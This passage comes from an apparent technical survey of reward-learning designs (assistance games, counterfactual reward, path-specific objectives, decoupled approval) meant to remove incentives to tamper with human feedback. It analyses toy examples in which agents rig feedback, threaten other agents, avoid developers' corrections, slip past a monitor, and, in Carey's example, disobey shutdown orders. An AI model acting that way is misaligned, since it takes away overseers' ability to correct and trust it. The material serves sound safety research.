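The last row of the table shows a failure that better seed data of the same kind would not fix. Suppose the seed data comes from episodes with only the expert, where some users want rocks and others want diamonds. The reward model correctly learns that an object gives reward when the latest answer names it. When the fool later says "rock" and a rock gives a reward of 1, the reward is exactly what the model predicted, so the agent admits the experience without a check. A check would not have helped, because the copy that visits the fool scores 8. The theoretical current-reward-function optimizer avoids this by holding the answer fixed while it plans, whereas MCVL holds fixed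 only the rule that turns answers into rewards.

Designers could instead have the simulated runs keep using the expert's answer after a visit to the fool, much as the special simulator for Tomato Watering ignored the bucket's illusion. But to build such a simulator, they would already have to know which answers to trust.

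## Learning the intended reward directly from feedback

In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward as a hidden fact and uses feedback only as evidence about it. A designer who knows that the fool's answers are worthless has to build that knowledge into the agent's model of how people give feedback. If the model correctly describes the fool as someone who always says "rock", the fool's "rock" provides no evidence, so the agent's estimate of what the user wants doesn't change.

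### Rewards the agent never observes

In online reward modeling, the user's wishes $\Theta_*$ affect the agent's reward only through the feedback. Direct learning removes the arrows from feedback to reward and draws an arrow from $\Theta_*$ to each reward instead. The agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_*),$$

which it can estimate but may never observe, even when the episode is over.

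To make the estimate, it needs a prior $P(\Theta_*)$ and a likelihood $P(D_t \mid \Theta_*, S_t)$. The likelihood gives the probability of each piece of feedback for everything the user might want and every situation in which the user might be asked. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

$$P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid S_{1:t}, D_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(\Theta_* = \theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(D_i \mid \Theta_* = \theta, S_i).$$

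The best-known design of this kind comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the person knows. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone specifying either as a goal. Researchers now often call such a setup an assistance game. Planning over every belief the robot might come to hold takes a lot of computation, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits a system called AssistanceZero with the first scalable approach, which provided useful help in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

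In the three-state game, a direct learner with the correct likelihood looks for diamonds, as a TI-ignoring agent does. The two behave differently before any feedback has been given. If a direct learner starts a ten-state episode with no answer and thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, its expected reward from collecting rocks for nine steps is 4.5. If it asks the expert first, it has eight steps left and knows which to collect, so its expected reward is 8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 5. It therefore asks, which a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do.

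### Why the agent cannot plan to shift its own estimate

A direct learner that could choose its beliefs would choose to believe that the user wants rocks, which are easy to collect. Everitt and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent cannot plan for this. For every policy $\pi$ and every possible intended reward $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid S_{1:m}, D_{1:m}) \;\middle|\; \pi\right] = P(\Theta_* = \theta).$$

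The agent's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it might hold after hearing feedback, weighted by their probability. Suppose it is 50% sure that the user wants rocks, and it asks an adviser who is right 90% of the time. It has a 50% chance of ending up 90% sure and a 50% chance of ending up 10% sure, which averages to 50%. If the agent is certain that an adviser will say "rock", it must think the adviser would say so whatever the user wants, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief unchanged.

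This removes the motive to push the estimate in a particular direction. The value of collecting rocks is proportional to the probability that the user wants them, so an agent committed to collecting rocks would gain only by raising that probability on average, which no policy can do.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process with this property "unriggable". They reserve "uninfluenceable" for the stronger property that facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them. (The 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper uses "uninfluenceable" for the weaker property.) In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent the child asks and what that parent says. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals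 a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. This makes the process riggable, like the naive reward model that treats both the expert's and the fool's feedback as accurate.

Unriggability, the weaker property, still allows manipulation. For example, a chess program might play white or black depending on a coin toss and normally get its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the program gains because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Direct learning rules this out because the user's wishes are fixed from the start. Another way to make learning uninfluenceable is to base rewards on the feedback that a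 fixed, safe policy would have received.

### The motive to find out more

Although the agent cannot expect to shift its belief in a chosen direction, it can expect to make the belief more definite, and this pays. If $q$ is the probability that the user wants rocks, the best available action earns

$$V(q) = \max\{\,q,\; 0.25\,(1-q)\,\}$$

per step. An undecided agent collects rocks and expects 0.5. Once it knows the answer, it expects 1 or 0.25 with equal probability, an average of 0.625. The gain comes from being able to change its action when the answer is "diamond".

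Everitt and Hutter show that more information is the only thing such an agent can have reason to seek from the feedback, under three assumptions like the ones they made about the reward function. The feedback must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Feedback showing that a user wants diamonds would carry such information if the user also helped to dig for them. Finally, the reward must not depend on the feedback itself. If it did, for example because the user enjoyed giving praise, the agent would have a reason to seek praise for its own sake.

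Every path from the feedback to a reward then runs through the agent's later actions, so the information rule applies. Unlike the calorie system, which uses a step counter, this agent gets its information from a person.

The motive has good effects when the likelihood is right. The agent benefits from keeping the user able to answer, so it has a reason to maintain the channel that a TI-ignoring agent would let decay. It also has a reason to avoid commitments that the user might regret. One example is the machine that makes 8 diamonds in ten states, or 7 if the agent first fits an off switch. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that a diamond is worth +1 and otherwise thinks it is worth −1, and that the user will say which as soon as the machine starts. The machine's expected value is 8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.8 without the switch and 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 with it, so the agent fits the switch, which lets it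 stop the machine before it makes any unwanted diamonds.

At 95% confidence, the values are 7.2 and 6.65, and the agent leaves the switch out. A more confident agent is also less willing to ask the expert. In a ten-state episode, an agent that is more than two-thirds sure that the intended reward is for rocks collects them without asking. In a hundred-state episode, it keeps asking until it is about 96% sure.

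The motive can also be too strong. Everitt and Hutter worry about an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. If an undecided agent in the hundred-state game needed several steps to get a reliable answer, up to 19 steps of questioning would be worthwhile. A sensible intended reward would penalize the user's distress, but the agent can take this penalty into account only if one of the reward functions it considers possible includes it. In the small game, the possible reward functions depend only on rocks and diamonds, so the agent receives no penalty for harassing the user.

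### When other agents hear the feedback

Privacy fails as soon as somebody else acts on what the user says. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two people who each have an assistant that makes vaccines. A person with preference $\theta$ receives

$$\theta N_1 + (1-\theta) N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers made of two types. Each person says which type they prefer, and each assistant then makes either 90 of one type or 50 of both. Both assistants are direct learners, and neither gains by distorting what its own user says. But one can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the other team's user does best to give in and withhold honest feedback. The threat pays because that user's assistant would have acted on the feedback.

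Their remedy is to have each assistant assume that people want similar things, so that the other user's honest answer gives it useful information. An assistant should make 90 of one type only if its user's preference for that type is above 5/9. Suppose it assumes that the two users' preferences differ by less than 1/18. If the users name different types, both preferences must lie within 1/18 of an even split, so making 50 of each is best for everyone. In this game, an assistant gains more from learning this than from the threat.

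Commenting on a longer post about the same work by Ward (2022), Rohin Shah called this a temporary solution at best, because an assistant that has learned all it can about its own user no longer needs the other user to be honest. Ward agreed that this was a problem and was unsure whether to endorse the assumption. Ward also proves in the post that if a manipulator could make a person do anything, and would choose the same behavior whatever that person wanted, an observer learns nothing about the person's wishes from their behavior. The fool's answers are uninformative in this way, and an observer who only suspects such manipulation still has to discount the evidence.

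People can also distort feedback on purpose. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study several raters who misreport their preferences to steer a shared system. With existing methods, one dishonest rater can do arbitrarily large harm to the group's overall welfare. With $k$ raters, any method that removes the advantage of lying must do $k$ times worse than the best policy in the worst case.

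### Where the likelihood comes from

An agent can learn how often the fool says "rock", but it cannot check whether the fool was right, because it never observes the intended reward. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the designer must supply the likelihood.

More data does not remove this need. Suppose that across many users, the expert says "rock" half of the time and the fool says it every time. The expert may be honest, while the fool says the same thing to everyone. Or all the users may want rocks, in which case the fool is honest and the expert answers at random. Both explanations predict the same answers. A designer can rule out the second by telling the agent that half of all users want diamonds, but the agent has not observed this, so it is also an assumption about the intended reward.

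The following calculation extends Everitt and Hutter's small game and does not come from their paper. The user wants diamonds. The agent starts undecided and believes that the expert and the fool are each right 90% of the time. The expert has said "diamond" and is no longer available, so the agent is 90% sure of diamonds. A search then has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and a rock has an expected value of 0.1. Before it starts searching, the agent considers asking the fool for a second opinion:

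| Fool's answer | Probability, according to the agent | Belief in diamonds afterwards | Best choice | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Diamond" | 82% | 98.8% | Diamonds | 0.247 |
| "Rock" | 18% | 50% | Rocks | 0.5 |

The average over both answers is 0.2925 per step. In a six-state episode, five searches are worth 5 × 0.225 = 1.125, while asking first and then acting for four steps is worth 4 × 0.2925 = 1.17. The agent therefore asks the fool in episodes of six or more states. It hears "rock", collects rocks until the end and earns an intended reward of 0. If it had ignored the fool, it would have found an average of 1.25 diamonds in six states and 24.75 in a hundred.

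This agent has no motive to tamper, yet it ends up exactly where the standard reinforcement learner did. It expected the question to leave its average belief in diamonds at 90%, as the identity requires (0.82 × 98.8% + 0.18 × 50% = 90%), so it did not ask in the hope of hearing "rock". But the fool always says "rock", so the belief always falls to 50%. The identity applies to what the agent expects, and it protects the user only if those expectations are correct.

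A smaller error could also lead the agent to ask the fool. If it believed the fool was right 70% of the time, it would still ask in episodes of 93 states or more. Below about 69%, it would never ask, because no answer from the fool could change what it does. After enough episodes, an agent might notice that it keeps hearing an answer it expected only 18% of the time. That would show that its model was wrong, but the error could be in its beliefs about the fool, the expert or what users want.

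### Two people can mean different things by the same action

Designers usually derive the likelihood by assuming that people act more or less rationally. In the common "Boltzmann" version, a person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value to that person and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Everitt and Hutter note that such a formula does not describe feedback the agent has corrupted, because that feedback need not be rational in this sense.

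The formula can mislead a robot even when nobody has corrupted anything, because people act differently when they are teaching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples. A robot that expected this and had no other information would estimate the value of a staple at 0.75 on average and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead made one of each, which is worth 0.02 less to them than two staples, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. A person who knows how the robot learns therefore has a reason to act differently from what the robot expects.

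Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that ignoring this can leave a person unable to correct a robot at all. The two take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, which we can call A and B. After two blocks, shape A needs the next one at the side, while shape B can take it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. A block at the side is then certain if the person wants A and has a 50% chance if they want B. If the robot's belief in A was $b$, it becomes

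$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This stays below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of B, it completes B whatever the person does, and modeling the person as more rational doesn't change this.

Their remedy is a likelihood for people who choose actions with the robot's conclusions in mind. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to leave no doubt, so a block at the side now means A. They prove that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step. Earlier researchers had questioned such methods because they may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether the person is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the method gives the person more control over the robot whether or not the person is teaching. That may not hold for a user who wanted B but casually put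 a block at the side, since the robot would infer A. The new likelihood makes the robot easier to correct, but the designer still has to know how users behave.

### Behavior does not determine what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an agent could not work out the right likelihood just by watching people, however clever it is and however long it watches. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, a rule that turns reward functions into behavior and contains all of the person's skills and biases. The agent sees only the behavior $p(R)$. Even if it knows that behavior perfectly, any reward function fits the behavior when paired with a suitable planner.

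A user who says "diamond" might want diamonds and speak honestly, want rocks and always say the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and say "diamond" out of habit. Specifying the likelihood therefore requires a judgment about which planners, or ways of turning preferences into statements, are plausible. Without that judgment, any policy the agent follows will, under some reward function, fall short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

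Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this makes a person's wishes harder to infer, because a realistic account has to describe both the wishes and the person's many biases. It is simpler to say that the person wants to do exactly what they do, or that they want nothing and just behave that way. Another account, almost as simple as the realistic one, says that the person has the opposite wishes and pursues them in the opposite way. The argument is partly informal, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the person, and someone could construct a language that favors the right answer.

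Their result does not rule out that designers can write a good likelihood. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they already share the necessary assumptions, such as that the expert tells the truth. The designer has to supply these assumptions because the agent cannot learn them from observation alone.

Recent work still specifies many of these assumptions by hand. In the assistance game of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the person's choices are noisy, but both players initially know the amount of noise and the prior over the person's utility function. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets an adversary choose a new preference in each round, but only from a set specified in the game's definition. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the deeper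 assumption that the person has a utility function at all, which the agent treats as certain even when it is unsure which function the person has.

### Ignored shutdown orders

A mistake in the agent's model matters most when the user notices the result and tries to stop the agent. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a game in which the attempt fails. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows $\theta$, and the robot treats the person's advice as evidence about it.

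In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The risky action then seems worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no belief about $\theta$, and therefore no advice, could change the robot's choice. In half of these cases the user loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the user loses on average whatever advice they give.

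Adding a shutdown order before the loss occurs does not help. The robot treats the order as more evidence about $\theta$ and disobeys it because it expects to gain by continuing. More evidence would not correct the robot either, since its beliefs concern only $\theta$ and the error is in something else. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure.

If the designers instead force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can advise the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the order can reach it if there is a way around. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down when it should be working. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received works if the robot would lose something by avoiding the button,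 but fails if it would gain even slightly.

An earlier proposal had the robot obey every order during a trial period and keep obeying afterwards if its model had predicted the orders badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model of the world treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the trial and then always performs the bad action. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work despite errors in the rest of the system. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module even if its prior or reward function were wrong, and Carey leaves open how to provide one.

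### Keeping the learning process open to correction

The 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper suggests letting the designers correct a wrong likelihood while the agent is running. The designers also make the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the likelihood, so that it has no reason to resist them.

In the six-state example, suppose the agent has asked the fool, and the developers then tell it that the fool says "rock" to everyone. The agent reinterprets the answer, and its belief in diamonds returns from 50% to 90%. It spends its four remaining steps searching and finds one diamond on average, instead of none. An agent that foresaw the correction and cared about its effects would have tried to avoid the developers, because under its old model four rocks were worth 2 and four searches only 0.5.

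This repair gives up part of what made direct learning attractive, because the agent's actions can once again affect what it learns to value, this time by affecting the developers who adjust the likelihood. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". An agent that ignores future changes to the likelihood has no motive to exploit this, but it also has no motive to ask for a correction or to protect the developers from being misled. For example, it will question the user about rocks and diamonds but never ask anyone whether the fool's feedback can be trusted.

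## Rewards based on the feedback a safe policy would have received

A designer who doesn't know how far to trust each adviser may still know a way of acting that would keep the agent away from the bad ones. With counterfactual reward, the designer specifies this as a fixed *safe policy*, which never has to run in the real world. The agent chooses its own actions, and the results are scored by the reward function that the reward model would have learned if the safe policy had been acting instead.

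Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent that must maximize the reward function somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change its goal, but one that must maximize whatever reward function will be there an hour from now can write its own. A third agent must maximize the reward function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what people would otherwise have written.

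The safe policy doesn't have to be good at the task. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. It gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one and each time it asks for identification. Half of the visitors are adults, and their looks suggest the right age group two-thirds of the time. People check 1% of the visitors, correct any mistakes and subtract 1 from the robot's reward for each. A robot that goes by looks averages about 0.50 per visitor, while one that gives everybody a wristband averages 0.99.

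Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the incentive by making the reward depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot always checked identification. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The policy of always checking identification works as a reference because the wristbands it would have produced are correct. It would be a terrible way to run the bar, since it annoys every visitor, hands out drinks at random and averages −1.

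### How the agent scores a plan

Everitt and Hutter apply the idea to reward modeling. To evaluate a plan, the agent takes five steps:

1. It predicts the states $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and the feedback $D_1, \dots, D_m$ that the plan would lead to.
2. It treats this whole predicted episode as evidence about the user and the environment.
3. From that evidence, it predicts the feedback $\tilde D_1, \dots, \tilde D_m$ that the same user would have given if the safe policy had chosen every action.
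4. It passes the hypothetical feedback to an ordinary reward model, which returns the parameters $\tilde\Theta = RM(\tilde D_1, \dots, \tilde D_m)$.
5. It scores the states from the first step with those parameters:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(S_i; \tilde\Theta).$$

In the grid with two advisers, a safe policy that stays in the left half of the map can reach the expert but not the fool. The hypothetical feedback therefore contains only the expert's answers, and the agent uses them to score every plan, including plans that visit the fool. The reward model can use each answer without correcting for tampering, because it never receives one the agent has corrupted.

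A twin network shows why the incentive disappears. Balke and Pearl introduced this kind of diagram in 1994. It has one row of nodes for what actually happens and another for what would have happened. The two rows share the first state and the user's wishes $\Theta_*$. The safe policy determines the actions in the hypothetical row, so those actions are chance nodes, not decisions. Each reward has arrows from the actual state and the hypothetical feedback.

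In ordinary reward modeling, the tampering path was $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_2$. The twin network has no arrow from the actual feedback $D_2$ to any reward. This feedback leads only to the agent's later decisions, through information links, and no arrow runs from an actual decision into the hypothetical row. By the information rule, the agent's only possible incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about what the user would have told the safe policy. Like a direct learner, the agent has a reason to ask questions and to keep the user able to answer.

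### When the safe policy would have met the fool

The three-state game starts with the expert's answer in both worlds. Suppose again that the answer is "diamond" and a search succeeds 25% of the time. The table shows how a standard learner and two counterfactual agents score three plans.

| Plan | Standard learner | Safe policy never asks the fool | Safe policy asks the fool first | Intended reward |
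|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for diamonds twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ask the fool, then collect a rock | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Collect two rocks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent looks for diamonds if the safe policy avoids the fool, but it collects rocks from the start if the safe policy would have asked the fool. It doesn't visit the fool itself, because it already knows what the fool would have said and the visit would waste a step. Someone monitoring the agent for suspicious visits would therefore see none, even though the user would get no diamonds.

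The safe policy doesn't have to be that bad for the agent to choose rocks over searching. If it would have asked the fool with probability $q$ and otherwise nobody, a rock is worth $q$ per step and a search is worth $0.25(1-q)$, so the agent switches to rocks once $q$ is above 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues tested counterfactual agents in a small grid based on their example of a child choosing a career. The father stands one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Money to the north gives a banker a reward of 10, a stethoscope to the south gives a doctor a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks, and remains half committed to each career if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's reference policy walks to the mother, so her answer determines its career. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 runs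 for each setting.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first setting, the standard agent walks to the mother to collect an answer it could already predict, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second, the standard agent avoids both parents, because asking would commit it to the less rewarding career. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

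The experiment shows that the method removes these odd behaviors, but it cannot show that the counterfactual agent learns the right goal, because the researchers both defined the mother's answer as correct and chose the policy that asks her. In the third setting, if the father were right, the counterfactual agent would average 2.25 and the standard agent would average 5.2.

### What replaces the likelihood

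A direct learner needs to know how reliable the fool is, which it can never check. If a counterfactual agent's safe policy hears only the expert, the agent instead needs to know how well the fool's answers predict the expert's, which it can learn from experience because it can observe both. The fool says "rock" to everyone, so the agent learns nothing from that answer about what the expert would say.

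This matters in the six-state example, where a direct learner that overrated the fool asked for a second opinion and ended up with rocks. A counterfactual agent has already received the expert's answer, "diamond", and knows that the safe policy would have received it too. It has nothing to gain from asking the fool, so it searches five times and finds 1.25 diamonds on average.

The counterfactual agent still can't tell whether the expert is honest, but this doesn't change its behavior, because it only has to predict the expert's answers. The designer has already decided whom to trust by choosing a safe policy that goes to the expert, so if the expert answered at random, the agent would carry out random instructions.

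Everitt and Hutter point out a further difference, which appears when both agents represent the user's wishes by a hidden variable in a model, as they can. If a programmer swapped the labels "wants rocks" and "wants diamonds" throughout that model, its predictions about what users say would stay the same, so the counterfactual agent would be unaffected. The direct learner would fetch the wrong object, because its reward depends on the variable itself.

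In exchange, the counterfactual agent needs a causal model from which it can infer what a particular user would have said, not just the average over all users. Half of users want rocks, so an agent that predicted only the average answer would value a rock at 0.5 and a search at 0.125. It would bring everyone rocks, for an average intended reward of 4.5 in a ten-state episode. An agent that uses the expert's actual answer to infer what this user would have told the safe policy averages 5.625. Everitt and Hutter expect the counterfactual computation to be about as demanding as full Bayesian reasoning.

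The mechanisms that produce feedback must also work the same way in both worlds. According to Everitt and Hutter's 2021 version, the agent can learn to estimate the hypothetical reward function if those mechanisms are learnable and stable. People could easily violate this condition. For example, a user might answer a powerful agent's questions more carefully than a harmless one's. An agent that had only seen the careful answers would then mispredict the feedback the safe policy would have received.

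### Corrections that the safe policy would not have prompted

In the quarry example, the user wants diamonds and an adviser speaks to anyone on the direct route. The example shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of safe policy. The counterfactual agent takes the direct route in all four cases below, which leaves it seven attempts to collect something. The table gives its intended reward.

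| Starting answer | Adviser on the direct route | Safe policy stays at the start | Safe policy takes the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diamond" (right) | Fool | 1.75 | 0 |
| "Rock" (wrong) | Expert | 0 | 1.75 |

A safe policy of staying at the start protects a correct starting answer from the fool. If the starting answer is wrong, the agent walks past the expert and hears "diamond" but still collects seven rocks, because an agent following the safe policy would not have heard the correction. A TI-ignoring agent would have accepted the correction. No single safe policy works in both rows, and a designer who already knew which row applied would not need the agent to find out.

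Everitt and Hutter suggest training the safe policy in a sealed simulation only until it is reasonably competent. Limited competence makes the policy less likely to manipulate anyone. But it also makes the policy less likely to discover strategies that a stronger agent would find, such as collecting broken glass instead of diamonds. If the safe policy would never have collected glass, the user would have had no reason to object to glass, so the agent could disregard an actual objection.

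As with direct learning, designers can limit the damage by making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If counterfactual reward caused trouble, the user could then replace it with a process that returns the current reward function, but the user would have to notice the trouble first.

Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that their method doesn't suit cases where people want to steer an agent through events in the actual world. For those cases, they base the reward on related events that the agent can't affect. In the concert example, a drink would count only if a person had checked the visitor's identification. The robot doesn't choose who gets checked, so giving out extra wristbands wouldn't help it.

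A similar method can train question-answering systems. Everitt and Hutter describe Armstrong's proposal to decide at random whether anybody reads the answer. If the system earns reward only when nobody has read it, it can't gain by influencing its readers. This requires no model of a hypothetical world, because the answer actually goes unread some of the time. Making the hypothetical world occur is much easier for a single answer than for a robot that spends months among people.

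### Leaving a delicate part of the world out of the objective

A designer might also want an agent to leave things other than feedback alone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalize the method to *delicate* states, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A user's political opinions are an example. Few people would trust a company to specify which opinions its recommender should encourage, and a system that tried to change users' opinions could do a lot of damage.

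Their objective builds on the natural direct effect, a concept from causal analysis. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test scores directly, and also indirectly through attendance. Suppose being able to watch the lecture again raises the average score by 5 points, while lower attendance reduces it by 8. The total effect is −3. The natural direct effect is the effect of putting the lecture online while keeping attendance at the level it would have had if the lecture were not online, which is +5.

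Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action and $Z$ the delicate state. The natural direct effect of $a$ on utility is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{\bar a}\right].$$

In the first term, $Z$ takes the value it would have had under the default, while everything else responds to $a$. The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. In an episode with many steps, an action could also affect the delicate state through other parts of the environment. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's actions or the rest of the environment. The *path-specific objective* counts only effects along the remaining arrows. No path then runs from a decision through the delicate state to utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive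 on that state.

The agent still needs a value for $Z$, and Farquhar and colleagues compare three sources:

- A policy baseline predicts how the delicate state would develop under a trusted policy. Counterfactual reward is the case in which the delicate state is the reward function.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state normally develops.
- A fixed state assumes that it stays as it is. Current-reward-function optimization does this with the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender does it with the user's original opinions.

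In the paper's simplest experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it. The agent can push that person into the river, and a standard agent does. The researchers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed when the agent evaluates its actions. The short path then looks blocked whatever the agent does, so it takes the long path.

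The agent does respond if the person's position changes for another reason. In a second version, it acts at random 10% of the time and sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then takes the short path, since the person is no longer in the way. Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility. With a penalty of 11 for pushing, the agent still averages 0.9. But its objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the river.

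Real applications require much more knowledge than this grid does. Designers have to draw the right causal graph and measure the delicate state, which is hard when that state is somebody's beliefs. Even experiments cannot determine path-specific effects without further assumptions, except for effects that take a single step. A simulator can supply these effects, but their accuracy then depends on how well it represents people.

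The method in *MONA* (2025), *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, removes different paths. An ordinary agent can have a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent can have one only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. This rules out plans that take several steps to benefit the agent, but the agent could still benefit from influencing the overseer within a single step.

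### No incentive to influence, and influence anyway

The lecturer who considers only the direct effect puts the lecture online, and attendance falls. The lecturer had no motive to lower attendance or to keep it up. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, *stability*. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if actions chosen for other reasons are unlikely to harm the delicate state.

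They compare this to the difference between safety and security in software. If a program makes people type out a full command before it deletes their files, accidental deletion becomes unlikely, but anyone who wants to delete the files still can. Path-specific objectives suit systems like this, which withstand accidents but not deliberate attacks. A reward program on an isolated computer may qualify. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political opinions may too, since people are influenced from many directions. Nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable, although an example can prove that it is unstable.

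Their simulation of a content recommender is unstable by design, because users always grow more interested in whatever topics they see. All three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more, whether or not it has an incentive to change users' preferences, because it shows people the same topics more often.

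Definitions of intention make the same distinction. *The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses a test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends to influence something if it would be content to act differently once that influence was guaranteed anyway. By this test, a recommender intends to influence a user if it shows extreme posts to make the user predictable, but not if it shows them because the user already likes them, even though the user might be radicalized in both cases.

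A designer could penalize the agent for changing the user's preferences at all. Ward and colleagues object that such an agent would have an incentive to *prevent* changes, including new interests the user would have developed without it. A path-specific objective avoids this but does not address echo chambers, in which a user's interests and a system's recommendations keep reinforcing each other. Adding a penalty for echo chambers would bring back some of the incentive the objective removed.

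Choosing a baseline also involves judging which influences are legitimate. In Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, a fixed-state baseline has the lock-in problem if Bob already believes the theories at the start. Bob returns to his natural preferences whenever the system leaves him alone, so a policy baseline of doing nothing would use those preferences from the second step on, and the system would stop showing him the theories. That seems better, but Carroll and colleagues point out that exactly the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. If the system were offering Bob an education that he would value only after receiving it, the same baseline would make it stop teaching him.

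## Scoring a different action from the one taken

Counterfactual reward requires a causal model that can predict what a person would have said in situations that never arose, but decoupled approval does not. The agent takes one action and asks a person to rate another, chosen independently. Training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely. Tampering can still inflate the rating, but this reinforces whichever action the person was rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that this removes the incentive to tamper under one strong assumption. It also reports experiments with neural networks in a simulated 3D world.

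### When the observed rating differs from the true one

At each step the agent submits a query $k$, which is whatever it wants feedback about. In state $s$, the person's true feedback is $\delta(s,k)$. Meanwhile the agent's action moves the world to a new state $s'$, and the feedback that reaches the agent is

$$\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k)).$$

The function $c$, called the *corruption function*, returns the true answer unchanged if nothing has interfered with the feedback. For a personal assistant, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines corruption as the difference between the preferences a user reports and the idealized preferences the user had before any manipulation.

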